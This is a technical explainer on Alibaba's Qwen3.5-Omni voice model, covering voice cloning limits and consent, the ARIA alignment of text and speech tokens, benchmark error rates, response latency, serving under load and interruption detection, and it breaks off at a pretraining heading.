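The Talker's voice prompt can carry such details because it can include codec frames from the recording as well as a written description. A 15-second sample comes to about 188 frames, or about 3,000 entries if each frame has 16, and the Talker can refer back to them throughout the conversation. If the speaker rolls an "r" in the sample, the Talker has an example to imitate when it next produces that sound.

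In this kind of cloning, the Talker continues in the voice of the prompt, much as a language model continues a text in the style of its opening. The model's parameters stay the same, whereas Alibaba's separate fine-tuning for particular speakers changes them.

Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from an embedding or from a speech sample with its transcript. The team describes the embedding as the option for real-time cloning, but writes that the sample preserves prosody better. A sample can also carry over unwanted features, such as an echo, refrigerator hum or a bored tone. A written description avoids this, but words like "warm" and "slightly hoarse" fit many different voices.

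### Volume, speed and emotion

A spoken request to change the volume, speed or emotion of the speech, such as "Speak more slowly", is part of the Talker's context, so it can affect the frames the Talker generates. The Qwen3.5-Omni report does not describe a separate mechanism for these requests.

Slower speech needs more frames for the same words. A sentence that lasts 3.2 seconds at normal speed takes 40 frames, and slowing it to 4 seconds takes 50. The Talker can put the extra time into pauses and vowels, as a person would, whereas stretching a finished recording slows everything equally. Generating different frames also helps with whispering, because the vocal cords do not vibrate in a whisper and turning down the volume of normal speech does not produce one.

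Traditional settings are easier to repeat exactly than spoken requests, because the same setting should work the same way every time. For example, Alibaba Cloud's *Custom Voice*, a call-center feature that uses a different speech model, has sliders for speed (−200 to 200) and volume (0 to 100). The effect of a spoken request to Qwen3.5-Omni depends on how the model interprets it, and the technical report includes no test of whether the model follows such requests.

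### Cloning limits and consent

Customers can clone a voice through a separate request before they start a conversation. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Voice Cloning API Reference* sets these limits:

- The sample should last 10 to 20 seconds, with a maximum of 60. It must include at least 3 seconds of continuous, clear speech.
- The file must be smaller than 10 megabytes and have one channel with at least 24,000 measurements a second.
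- An account can have up to 1,000 cloned voices. Alibaba deletes a voice that nobody has used for a year.
- Each voice costs $0.01, after an initial free allowance in some regions.

The guide also advises customers to record in a small room with soft furnishings, turn off fans and choose a script that suits the intended use. This advice makes sense if the Talker copies the sample's delivery and background sound as well as the voice.

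Voice cloning requires a recording with at least 24,000 measurements a second. AuT uses only 16,000, which suggests that the speech codec processes the recording. However, a voice created for Omni-Plus does not work with Omni-Flash. Alibaba may store a representation specific to each model, or the restriction may be purely administrative.

In April 2026 the guide covered only the two models for live conversation. A later Chinese version, Alibaba Cloud's *声音复刻API参考*, also covers the versions of Plus and Flash that handle uploaded files.

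Alibaba's rules on whose voice a customer may clone differ between services. The Qwen3.5-Omni API guide makes customers responsible for the ownership and legal use of the voice and refers them to the service agreement, but it does not explicitly require the recorded person's consent. The call-center feature requires explicit consent and prohibits celebrity voices.

The rules are strictest for people trying models on Alibaba's website. Under Alibaba Cloud's terms for these trials, users may clone only their own voice and may not use recordings of other people or minors. They may use the result only for the trial and must leave any "AI-generated" label in place. Alibaba promises to delete the original recording after cloning.

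The checks in Alibaba's Omni guide do not establish that the speaker consented to having their voice cloned. If a customer supplies a transcript, the server compares it with the recording and rejects the sample if the two differ too much. Cloning also fails if the recording contains political, pornographic or violent content. But a clear recording taken from someone's public video, with an accurate transcript and none of this content, would pass both checks. A service could ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence before cloning their voice, but the guide describes no such step.

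## Keeping text and speech in step: the ARIA method

The Talker produces speech at a steady rate, probably one codec frame every 80 milliseconds, but a text token can correspond to anything from a fraction of a syllable to most of a second of speech. The Talker has to track its position in the text despite this variation, while the Thinker is still generating the rest. Qwen3.5-Omni handles this with ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment), a rule about the order in which text and speech tokens may appear in the Talker's stream.

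### Why text and speech drift apart

Suppose the Thinker writes "The fee is $4.8M", which the tokenizer splits into eight tokens: "The", "fee", "is", "$", "4", the decimal point, "8" and "M". An unhurried speaker might take 3.2 seconds, or 40 frames, to read it aloud. The frame counts below are invented but realistic.

| Spoken word | the | fee | is | four | point | eight | million | dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
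| Frames | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Text token | The | fee | is | 4 | . | 8 | M | $ |

The dollar sign is the fourth token, but "dollars" is the last word spoken. The speaker also needs to see the "M" early, or they might read "$4.8" as "four dollars eighty".

Each token covers very little speech in languages that need many tokens per word. Rare names have the same problem in any language.

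The Qwen Team blames these mismatched rates for unstable speech, in which a model skips words, mispronounces them or reads numbers ambiguously. It does not report how often Qwen3-Omni made such mistakes.

### Earlier methods

Qwen3-Omni fed text and speech to its Talker on two parallel tracks. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes a design of this kind, in which each step of the sequence holds a text token and a speech frame side by side. If one text token enters at every step, the text in the example runs out after 8 steps, leaving the remaining 32 steps without text. The "M" enters at step 8, when the Talker is partway through saying "is", but the Talker doesn't need it until step 25. The Talker has to infer which words it has already spoken, because a token's position gives little indication of when to pronounce it.

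Other systems put text and speech in a single stream and alternate them at a fixed ratio. *CTC-TTS* (2026) lists CosyVoice 2, an earlier speech synthesizer from Alibaba, among them. GLM-4-Voice alternates 13 text tokens with 26 speech tokens. *TASTE-Streaming* (2026), which bases its streaming design mainly on CosyVoice 2, illustrates the method with one text token for every three speech tokens. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a streaming mode that alternates one text token with one 160-millisecond step of audio, so speech can start after a single text token. When the text ends, the audio continues alone.

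A fixed ratio works as long as the text stays ahead of the speech. A sentence in a language that the tokenizer handles poorly might have 40 text tokens and 60 speech tokens. Under GLM-4-Voice's pattern, the model would produce 52 speech tokens after receiving 26 text tokens. By then it should be pronouncing roughly the 35th text token, nine past the last one it received, so it would have to guess the missing words or leave them out. Using fewer speech tokens per text token would solve the problem for this sentence, but in most others the text would run much further ahead of the speech, as it does on parallel tracks.

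A third method is forced alignment. Software such as the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA) takes a recording and its transcript and finds when each word or sound begins and ends. Developers can then place each piece of speech next to its text in the training data. *CTC-TTS* notes that ELLA-V, which aligns audio with individual speech sounds, outperformed the unaligned system VALL-E.

But an aligner needs a model for each language, and usually a pronunciation dictionary, while Qwen3.5-Omni speaks 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects. Alignment also works only during training, because a live conversation has no finished recording to align. *Uni-Stream* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which the model learns where each chunk of speech ends from aligned examples, then predicts those boundaries itself when it speaks.

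### The rule

ARIA uses a single stream without an aligner or a fixed ratio. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens in any prefix of the sequence must not exceed the ratio for the whole item. (A prefix is everything from the start up to some point.) If the whole utterance has *T* text tokens and *S* speech tokens, and a prefix has *t* and *s*, the rule is:

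*s*/*t* ≤ *S*/*T*

The example has 8 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, counting one speech token per frame, so the limit is 5.

| Order of tokens | Highest ratio in any prefix | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 text, 40 speech | 40/8 = 5 | Yes |
| 3 text, 9 speech, 5 text, 31 speech | 40/8 = 5 | Yes |
| 1 text, 5 speech, repeated eight times | 5/1 = 5 | Yes |
| 4 text, 24 speech, 4 text, 16 speech | 24/4 = 6 | No |

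In the forbidden order, the Talker would have to say "four point eight" after receiving only "The fee is $".

The rule can also be written as *s* ≤ (*S*/*T*)*t*, where the right-hand side is a limit on the number of speech frames so far. In this example, each text token raises the limit by 5 frames. Text can run any distance ahead of speech, but speech has to stop when it reaches the limit. The limit is zero before any text arrives, so the stream always starts with text.

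The same inequality limits how the stream can end. Rearranged, it gives *S* − *s* ≥ (*S*/*T*)(*T* − *t*), so the remaining speech is always at least the average amount for the remaining text. In a sequence that follows the rule, the speech therefore cannot end before the text does, and here at least 5 frames follow the last text token.

The limit adapts to each utterance. It is 5 for the sentence about the fee and 1.5 for the sentence with 40 text tokens and 60 speech tokens. The Qwen Team says a main advantage is this flexibility across languages, including those the tokenizer encodes inefficiently.

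However, the rule restricts only the number of tokens, not which words they contain. The third order in the table satisfies it, but the Talker would have to start saying "four" at frame 10, when it has received only "The fee". The second order is much better because the whole amount arrives before the Talker starts to say it. The rule allows about 9.2 million ways to order these 48 tokens, or one in 41 of all possible orders, and the team does not explain how it chooses among them for training.

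Having some text in advance helps in pronouncing even ordinary words. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the", which sounds different in "the apple" and "the car". But waiting for more text delays the first sound, so a live system cannot simply choose the first order in the table.

### Using the rule in a live conversation

During training, the ratio is easy to compute because the whole utterance is available. In a live conversation, both totals are unknown because the Thinker hasn't finished the text and the Talker hasn't finished the speech. After "The fee is", the sentence might continue with "$4.8M", which gives a limit of 5. If it ended with "high" instead, the sentence might have 4 text tokens and 15 frames, for a limit of 3.75. After three text tokens, the Talker would be allowed 15 frames in the first case and 11 in the second.

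The Qwen Team does not say whether the system enforces the rule while it speaks, which it could do using an estimate such as the typical ratio for the language. The team might instead apply the rule only when it builds training sequences, so that the Talker learns to expect text in time, much as the models in *Uni-Stream* learn boundaries from aligned examples. This second possibility better fits the team's statement that ARIA lets the Talker continue coherently after any amount of initial text.

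The speeds of the two networks suggest that enforcement would seldom matter. With one request at a time, the team measured 5.6 milliseconds per text token for Omni-Flash's Thinker and 14.2 milliseconds per frame for its Talker, so the Thinker writes about twelve tokens while the Talker generates five frames. In Omni-Plus, the Thinker writes about four in that time. If each token entered the stream immediately, the text would nearly always be well ahead of the speech, except when the Thinker paused.

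### Reading short sentences aloud

In the Qwen Team's read-aloud tests, a speech recognizer transcribes the model's speech, and the word error rate (WER) is the share of words it gets wrong, or of characters in Chinese. These are the scores on SEED, a public set of short sentences:

| System | Chinese WER (%) | English WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-TTS, 1.7B version | 0.77 | 1.24 |
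| MiniMax-Speech | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Human recordings | 1.26 | 2.14 |

Qwen3.5-Omni makes 8 fewer errors per 10,000 characters in Chinese and 13 fewer per 10,000 words in English than Qwen3-Omni. The team calls the English score the best, but its comparison leaves out its own Qwen3-TTS, which did slightly better. Qwen3-TTS is far smaller than Omni-Plus and uses parallel tracks, the design that ARIA replaced.

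The human scores come from *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*. All five systems beat them, so SEED has little room left to show improvement, and the recognizer probably causes some of the remaining errors. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* also reports that pushing error rates down more aggressively consistently made speech less natural and expressive.

Differences in test conditions can change the results by more than the improvement from Qwen3-Omni to Qwen3.5-Omni. Cui and colleagues measured 1.41% in Chinese and 3.39% in English for Qwen3-Omni, well above the figures in the table. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026), the technical report on the successor, lists 2.54% in English for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus when it speaks in a custom voice, which the developers added by fine-tuning, instead of a cloned one.

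### Twenty-nine languages

The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3.5-Omni has the lowest WER in 22 of 29 languages. That total combines two tests with very different opponents:

| Test | Compared with | Languages | Lowest WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice, public test | MiniMax and ElevenLabs | 20 | 13 |
| Cloned voice, internal test | Human recordings only | 9 | 9 |
| Custom voice, both tests | ElevenLabs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-Audio and MiniMax | 29 | 10 |

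Only 13 of the 22 wins are against other systems. They include all ten languages that Qwen3-Omni could already speak, but only three of the ten others in the public test: Thai, Indonesian and Finnish. ElevenLabs was a weak competitor in Thai, with an error rate of 74%.

The other nine wins are against recordings of people. Beating them shows that a recognizer can transcribe the model's speech, but not that the model is better than its rivals. In Hebrew, for example, the recognizer got 16.2% of words wrong in the human recordings and 7.9% in the model's speech. Background noise, hesitation or an unusual accent can raise the error rate for human recordings.

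The custom-voice test does compare the model with rivals in these nine languages, and Qwen3.5-Omni wins only two, Tagalog and Persian. In Danish it has the highest error rate of the five systems, at 7.2%, against 2.6% for ElevenLabs. One of its ten wins overall, in Chinese, is by only 0.001 percentage points (0.785% against MiniMax's 0.786%). These results are more modest than "22 of 29", but the two kinds of test are not directly comparable, since the custom-voice test has more opponents and the team fine-tuned that voice on recordings in one language.

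The evidence that ARIA has an advantage in languages the tokenizer handles inefficiently is also mixed. With a cloned voice, Qwen3.5-Omni beats both rivals in Thai but loses in Arabic and Hindi. The team does not report how many tokens each language needs, so whether ARIA helps most in the languages that need the most tokens cannot be determined from these results.

Qwen3.5-Omni clones voices accurately as well, with the highest score for similarity to the sample voice in 15 of the 20 languages with competitors.

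### Speaking another language in the same voice

In the cross-lingual test, the sample recording is in one language and the model has to speak another in the same voice. The test covers 12 directions among Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Qwen3.5-Omni has the lowest error rate in 11 of them, although the team reports 10. The exception is Japanese to Chinese, where CosyVoice 3 has an error rate of 3.05% and Qwen3.5-Omni 3.55%. Including Qwen3-TTS in the comparison would reduce the count to 10, because that model has a slightly lower error rate from English to Chinese.

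This test shows a clearer improvement over Qwen3-Omni than SEED does. The average error rate across the 12 directions fell from 4.6% to 3.5%, and in the three directions into Japanese it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

The team highlights a 72% reduction in the Chinese-to-Korean error rate, but measures it against CosyVoice 3, which scored 14.4%. Qwen3-Omni had already reached 5.13%, so Qwen3.5-Omni's 4.03% is a much smaller improvement over its predecessor.

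### Long texts

A Talker has more chances to lose its place in a long text. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not test long speech separately, but the Qwen Team later ran such a test for *Qwen3.8-Omni*. The WERs below are for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, the live version of its successor.

| Test | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| SEED, cloned voice, Chinese | 0.99 | 0.74 |
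| SEED, cloned voice, English | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Cross-lingual, 12 directions | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Long speech, cloned voice, Chinese | 19.25 | 1.74 |
| Long speech, cloned voice, English | 4.52 | 1.59 |
| Long speech, custom voice | 6.30 | 1.83 |

The two models are fairly close on short sentences. In long Chinese speech, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus gets nearly 20% of characters wrong, compared with 7.71% for SeedAudio and 7.11% for MiniMax. It also drifts from the sample voice, with a similarity score of 0.597 compared with the successor's 0.820. The long-speech test is internal. The team does not break down the errors, so skipped words may account for only some of them.

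The successor also uses ARIA, so the method is compatible with accurate long speech, but ARIA alone did not make Qwen3.5-Omni accurate on long texts. Results for the older parallel-track design are also mixed. Qwen3-TTS had error rates of 2.4% in Chinese and 2.8% in English on its developers' own long texts, while Cui and colleagues measured 19.0% and 17.3% for Qwen3-Omni on a different set. Training probably affects accuracy more than the way a model combines text and speech.

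The same later tests cover naturalness and control, which word error rates do not measure. In listening comparisons, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus won 28.0% of the time, the successor 72.7% and Gemini 3.1 TTS Flash 74.2%. When asked for 20 speaking styles, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus produced the requested effect 61.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the successor. The Qwen Team credits ARIA with more natural speech, but these results suggest that Qwen3.5-Omni's speech still needed much improvement.

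### How much of the improvement comes from ARIA

No published test isolates ARIA's effect. The Qwen Team reports no comparison of two otherwise identical Talkers, one trained with ARIA and one with parallel tracks. Comparing Qwen3-Omni with Qwen3.5-Omni does not isolate the effect either, because the team also enlarged the model, changed the attention layers and expanded the training data. The team attributes the SEED scores to pretraining and later training on human preferences, without mentioning ARIA.

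*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* includes a suitable test for misread numbers. It has 1,375 cases with dates, prices, abbreviations, codes and formulas, and an AI judge checks whether each system reads the difficult part acceptably. The best of the six systems tested succeeded in 68.7% of the Chinese cases and 65.7% of the English ones. Qwen3-TTS, which uses parallel tracks, scored 57.0% and 60.5%. The comparison does not include Qwen3.5-Omni, so it is unclear whether ARIA reduces these mistakes, and a model could still mispronounce a formula even with perfect timing.

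Alibaba has kept ARIA in the model's successor. *Qwen3.8-Omni* confirms that the Realtime version still has a Thinker and a Talker, and that ARIA mixes their text and speech. Other developers do not appear to have adopted or independently tested the method.

In the closest experiment, Cui and colleagues tried three ways of generating speech with the same model, MiniCPM-o 4.5. Their adaptive method, TAIL, is for conversations in which the model takes in video and audio while it speaks. It varies the amount of text in each one-second chunk to match the time needed to say it. It also delays the speech for the last few tokens until the next chunk, so that the model can use the text that follows when generating that speech.

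| Method | Chinese WER (%) | English WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All text first, then speech | 1.44 | 2.70 |
| Fixed amount of text | 0.86 | 2.38 |
| Adaptive (TAIL) | 1.04 | 3.93 |

The fixed method made the fewest errors in both languages, so adapting the rate does not automatically make speech more accurate. But TAIL stops the text from running far ahead, so that the model does not keep describing something that has already changed, while ARIA lets the text run ahead and limits only the speech. The experiment also covers only Chinese and English, and a fixed ratio should cause the most trouble in languages that need many more tokens for the same amount of speech.

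## Response delay and serving many users

ARIA lets the Talker start speaking before the Thinker finishes the text, but the Thinker first has to process the question. In a live conversation, the system does most of this processing while the user is still talking.

### Processing the question before it ends

Before a language model can start answering, it has to process all the input tokens, which it does in parallel. If this step, called prefilling, began only when the user stopped talking, the user would wait longer for an answer to a longer question.

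Qwen3.5-Omni avoids this with chunked prefilling, which both earlier Omni models also use. The encoders output their vectors in chunks as the input arrives. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, once the Thinker has processed a chunk, it passes the resulting representations to the Talker, which takes them in while the Thinker works on the next chunk.

The whispered question about the oven lasted 2.4 seconds and came to 15 sound tokens. Suppose the system cuts it into three chunks of 0.8 seconds each (the Qwen Team has not published the real size):

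1. At 0.8 seconds, AuT encodes the first chunk and the Thinker processes its five tokens. The Talker then takes in the Thinker's representations of them.
2. At 1.6 seconds, the Thinker processes tokens 6 to 10. It can do so even if the Talker is still busy with the first chunk.
3. At 2.4 seconds, the user stops talking. Only tokens 11 to 15 remain. The Thinker processes them and can start writing the answer while the Talker takes in the last chunk.
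4. At about 2.6 seconds, the user hears the start of "Yes".

The saving is small for such a short question, because 15 tokens take hardly longer to process than five. It is much larger for video, because a minute of 720p video with sound, at one frame a second, is about 27,000 tokens, and the system can process nearly all of them before the question ends.

### Time to the first sound

First-packet latency is the time from the end of the user's input to the first playable piece of speech. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* and its predecessor give these figures, in milliseconds:

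| Model | Simultaneous requests | Audio input | Video input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 234 | 547 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4 | 728 | 1,517 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6 | 1,172 | 2,284 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 1 | 235 | 426 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 4 | 298 | 891 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 8 | 352 | 1,625 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 1 | 435 | 651 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 4 | 619 | 1,515 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 8 | 955 | 1,980 |

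For a single user with audio input, Flash is no faster than Qwen3-Omni, but it slows down much less under load. Qwen3-Omni's audio delay increased fivefold with six simultaneous requests, while Flash's increased by only 50% with eight. Most of the difference comes from the Thinker, whose time to first text token rose from 88 to 673 milliseconds in Qwen3-Omni and from 80 to 103 milliseconds in Flash.

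Flash is probably about the same size as Qwen3-Omni, so size probably doesn't explain the gain. The smaller KV cache may have helped, but it matters most for long inputs, and the Qwen Team measured Qwen3-Omni's 234-millisecond delay without any earlier conversation. Faster hardware or better scheduling could account for much of the rest, but the team does not name the hardware for either model.

#### Why video takes longer

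With one user, video adds 191 milliseconds to Flash's delay, 175 of them because the Thinker takes longer to produce its first token. In Plus, the Thinker's slower first token accounts for 215 of the 216 milliseconds added. The last frame before the end of the question is a likely cause, since a 720p frame takes 880 tokens, compared with five for the last chunk of sound in the example above. The Qwen Team also does not mark the image encoder as a streaming component, presumably because it needs a whole frame before it can start.

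With eight users, the system has to process eight video streams, and Flash's delay reaches 1.6 seconds. The successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, adds a setting that reduces this load by cutting the number of video tokens to a quarter when fine detail is unnecessary, according to Alibaba Cloud's developer reference *Qwen-Omni-Realtime client events*.

Video input adds little delay to the new Talker. Qwen3-Omni's Talker took 57 milliseconds to produce its first token with audio input and 210 with video. Flash's Talker takes 56 and 61 milliseconds to produce its first chunk of sound. The team doesn't explain the change. The Talker may take in nearly all the visual input before the Thinker starts generating text, or it may receive a condensed version. A condensed version would fill the Talker's 64k context much more slowly than a token-for-token copy.

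#### Why the parts do not add up

Qwen3-Omni's total delay of 234 milliseconds is the sum of 72 for preparing and encoding the last piece of input, 88 for the Thinker's first token, 57 for the Talker's first token, 14 for the MTP module and 3 for Code2Wav. For Flash, the published parts are 80 milliseconds for the Thinker, 56 for the Talker and 3 to 5 for Code2Wav, which add up to about 140, but the total is 235.

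According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the rows do not add up to the total because ARIA mixes text and speech in one stream, so the total follows the longest chain of dependent steps. This can't be the full explanation, because overlapping steps would make the total smaller than the sum of the rows, and it is larger in all twelve published cases. Some steps must therefore be missing from the list.

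One missing step is the preparation and encoding of the last input, which is listed separately only in the Qwen3-Omni figures. The Talker may also have to wait for text. If it needed ten more text tokens before it could speak, the Thinker would take another 56 milliseconds in Flash and 174 in Plus, leaving about 40 milliseconds in both variants for preparing the input. Ten is only a guess that fits the single-user audio figures. With eight users, it leaves more than 260 milliseconds unexplained in Plus, so requests probably also queue between the stages.

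The team warns against comparing Plus directly with Flash because it ran them on different amounts of hardware and divided each model across that hardware differently. Spreading a large model over more processors can reduce its delay, so the increase from 235 milliseconds for Flash to 435 for Plus doesn't show how much more computation Plus needs or how much more it costs to run.

### Keeping the speech flowing

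Once speech has started, the system must generate it faster than the user hears it. With one user, the published real-time factors are 0.47 for Qwen3-Omni, 0.178 for Flash and 0.187 for Plus. These figures are not directly comparable, because only the Qwen3-Omni figure counts the Thinker and Code2Wav as well as the Talker and its MTP module.

The table uses the older formula for all three models. The sums were recalculated from the published component times, with Code2Wav at 4 milliseconds for the new models, and are not Alibaba's own results.

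| One user, audio input | Thinker | Talker and MTP | Code2Wav | Sum | Divided by 80 ms | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.3 ms | 21.1 ms | 3 ms | 37.4 ms | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 5.6 ms | 14.2 ms | 4 ms | 23.8 ms | 0.30 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 17.4 ms | 14.9 ms | 4 ms | 36.3 ms | 0.45 | 0.187 |

By the same formula, Flash takes about a third less time than Qwen3-Omni, and Plus takes almost as long as Qwen3-Omni. That is still a good result for Plus, which is much larger, though the hardware may differ. With eight users, the older formula gives a factor of 0.43 for Flash and 0.79 for Plus. Qwen3-Omni's published factor with six users was 0.66.

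However, the older formula overstates the work. It counts one text token for every frame of speech, but "The fee is $4.8M" has 8 text tokens and 40 frames. At that ratio, the figure for Plus with eight users falls from 0.79 to 0.46. The formula also adds up the networks' times as if they ran one after another, although they can run simultaneously on different processors. If the Talker is the slowest stage, its time alone is a reasonable measure. By any of these calculations, all the models generate speech faster than it plays.

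### Serving many users on the same hardware

Graphics processors handle several requests more efficiently together because they can load the network's parameters once and apply them to a token from each request. Flash's Talker generates 70 frames a second for one user and 389 in total for eight, or about 49 each. Each user needs only 12.5. If the total stayed at 389 as more users joined, it would be enough for 31 people listening at once. At least with video, the delay before speech would become a problem long before there were that many users.

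The Talker usually takes longer than the Thinker. For the sentence about the fee, Plus with eight users would spend about 0.27 seconds on the text and 1.03 seconds on the speech. *vLLM-Omni* (2026), a paper on open software used to run Qwen3-Omni, reports that this model's Talker also takes longer because it runs many more steps. vLLM found that the Talker and Code2Wav reach their limits while the Thinker still has spare capacity, so it runs extra copies of those two and only one of the large Thinker.

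vLLM also measured how much each improvement in the software helped. Its test used Qwen3-Omni on three graphics processors, with 64 simultaneous requests to speak short English texts. Each row adds one change to those above it.

| Change | Average time to first sound | Real-time factor | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing requests in batches | 5,884 ms | 1.15 | 2.2 |
| Recording and replaying GPU operations | 2,790 ms | 0.59 | 8.6 |
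| Passing on partial results | 655 ms | 0.63 | 9.3 |
| Preparing data in the background | 631 ms | 0.47 | 11.3 |
| Second copies of the Talker and Code2Wav | 632 ms | 0.47 | 11.7 |

At first the processors spent much of their time waiting for instructions. Recording and replaying a fixed series of operations removed most of this waiting, and the Qwen Team uses the same technique for its MTP module and codec decoder. Passing on partial results reduced the delay before speech the most. Before this change, the Talker waited for the Thinker's complete text, and Code2Wav waited for a large batch of frames. The change is the output-side counterpart of chunked prefilling. It slightly raised the real-time factor, probably because many small transfers take more work than a few large ones.

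The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a later test of Qwen3-Omni on two Nvidia H200 processors. The average real-time factor stayed below 1 with up to 32 simultaneous requests, but the wait for the first token kept growing as the number of requests rose.

*vLLM-Omni* made Qwen3-Omni roughly ten times faster through software alone, cutting its real-time factor by 90.7% compared with a baseline that lacked many of vLLM-Omni's optimizations. The Qwen Team measured Qwen3.5-Omni on an internal version of vLLM, so its speed figures depend heavily on software that nobody else can run.

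### How long a caller really waits

The Qwen Team labels its latencies "theoretical". The latency for the Thinker's first token is counted from when the server receives the input, so it excludes network time in both directions. The sample program in Alibaba Cloud's guide also reads the microphone in 200-millisecond pieces, so the start of each piece waits that long before leaving the user's computer.

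The system also has to detect when the user has finished speaking. By default, it waits for 800 milliseconds of silence, according to Alibaba Cloud. Adding Flash's published latency of 235 milliseconds brings the total to 1,035 milliseconds. Developers can set the wait anywhere from 200 milliseconds to 6 seconds, but a shorter wait makes the model more likely to interrupt when the user pauses to think. Push-to-talk mode has no wait, because the user's software signals the end of the question.

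The research firm Artificial Analysis has measured the delay from outside. Its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives the average time to first audio on a set of spoken reasoning questions:

| Hosted live model | Published latency, one user | Measured by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.23 s | 0.88 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 0.24 s | 0.79 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.44 s | 2.64 s |

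An earlier outside test of Qwen3-Omni's live service, reported in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), found an average delay of 0.70 seconds, which roughly agrees with the other measurement of that model.

Flash takes about 0.55 seconds longer than its published latency, which the network and a busy server could easily explain. They are less likely to explain the extra 2.2 seconds for Plus, because the network should delay both variants about equally and the Qwen Team reports a latency of less than a second even with eight simultaneous requests. Alibaba's public service may handle far more requests at once, or give each one less hardware than the team's test did.

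Flash's 0.79 seconds is also less than the default wait for silence. Artificial Analysis must therefore have used a shorter wait or left it out, and a caller on the default setting would probably wait longer than 0.79 seconds for the reply. Among newer rivals on the same leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Live is faster than Flash, at 0.39 seconds, and the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 are slower, at 1.24 and 1.34.

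Long conversations could add to the delay. In vLLM's test of a single request with a long context, Qwen3-Omni took 3.2 seconds to produce its first sound, and 1.8 seconds after further optimization. Hybrid attention should reduce this delay in Qwen3.5-Omni, but the Qwen Team has not published the model's latency at different context lengths.

A faster reply doesn't guarantee a better conversation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that people generally prefer faster live voice systems when they compare them without knowing their names. Yet Flash, which starts speaking more than three times as quickly as Plus, scores 816 on the firm's preference scale, while Plus scores 846. The 30-point gap may be due to chance, since the scores have a margin of error of up to 75 points. But Flash's speed evidently did not give it a clear lead, perhaps because Plus completed 62.7% of the tasks in those conversations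 and Flash only 29.5%.

### Telling an interruption from a murmur

The silence timer is a form of voice activity detection (VAD), which uses acoustic features to decide whether someone is speaking, without using the meaning of the words. If a user says "My account number is..." and stops to find the card, the timer therefore treats the pause as the end of the turn. If the user says "mm-hm" while the model is talking, a detector that reacts to any speech stops the reply, as it would for "Wait, I meant the other account".

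*AdaptDuplex* (2026), a study of turn-taking, found that plain VAD can handle pauses very badly. Qwen3-Omni with VAD wrongly started to speak in 99.3% of artificial pauses and 94.9% of pauses in real conversations. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which takes in sound while it speaks, did so in 27.0% of the artificial pauses and 46.3% of the real ones.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni uses semantic interruption, which is meant to make the model stop when a user wants to speak but continue through a cough, a television or a murmur of agreement. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* attributes this to "native turn-taking intent recognition", but describes no component, training data or test for it. The word "native" suggests that the Thinker makes the decision itself. The Thinker already processes the user's audio in chunks, so its representations could help distinguish "mm-hm" from the start of an objection.

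On 31 March 2026, the day after the launch, Alibaba Cloud's guide advertised semantic interruption, but developers could select only the acoustic detector. The later *Qwen-Omni-Realtime client events* adds a detector called semantic_vad, which filters out murmurs and background noise, though the acoustic detector remains the default. Because developers can switch semantic_vad on and off, it could well be a separate program on the server, but Alibaba has not published enough to show whether it is.

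OpenAI discloses more about its equivalent. According to OpenAI's *server events*, a turn detection model works with VAD and estimates the probability that the user has finished speaking. If the user trails off with "uhhm", the probability is low and the system waits longer. OpenAI warns that this can add delay. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio-Realtime client events* also gives slightly more detail about a related speech model, whose "smart_turn" detector combines acoustic cues with the meaning of the words.

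If such a detector reacts too readily, a murmur cuts the reply short, but if it waits for more evidence, the model talks over the user. Alibaba Cloud offers a second semantic detector for the successor model, intended for customer service, that lets callers interrupt more easily but still ignores noise.

When a user interrupts, the system has to stop playback as well as the Talker. At a real-time factor of 0.178, Flash can generate more than five seconds of speech for every second the user hears. If the server sends it all at once, several seconds of unplayed speech will still be on the user's device when they interrupt. The device has to discard it, and one of Alibaba Cloud's sample programs includes a function that does this. The commands that Alibaba Cloud lists for developers can cancel a reply, but none reports how much of it was played. The conversation history may therefore still contain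 sentences the user never heard, and the model might refer back to them.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version of Full Duplex Bench that tests whether a model waits through pauses, takes its turn, responds to interruptions and keeps talking when the user says "yeah". Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 72.7% and the newer Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime-Plus scored 98.4%. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard has no score on this test for either variant of Qwen3.5-Omni.

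## Pretraining: the stages and the data

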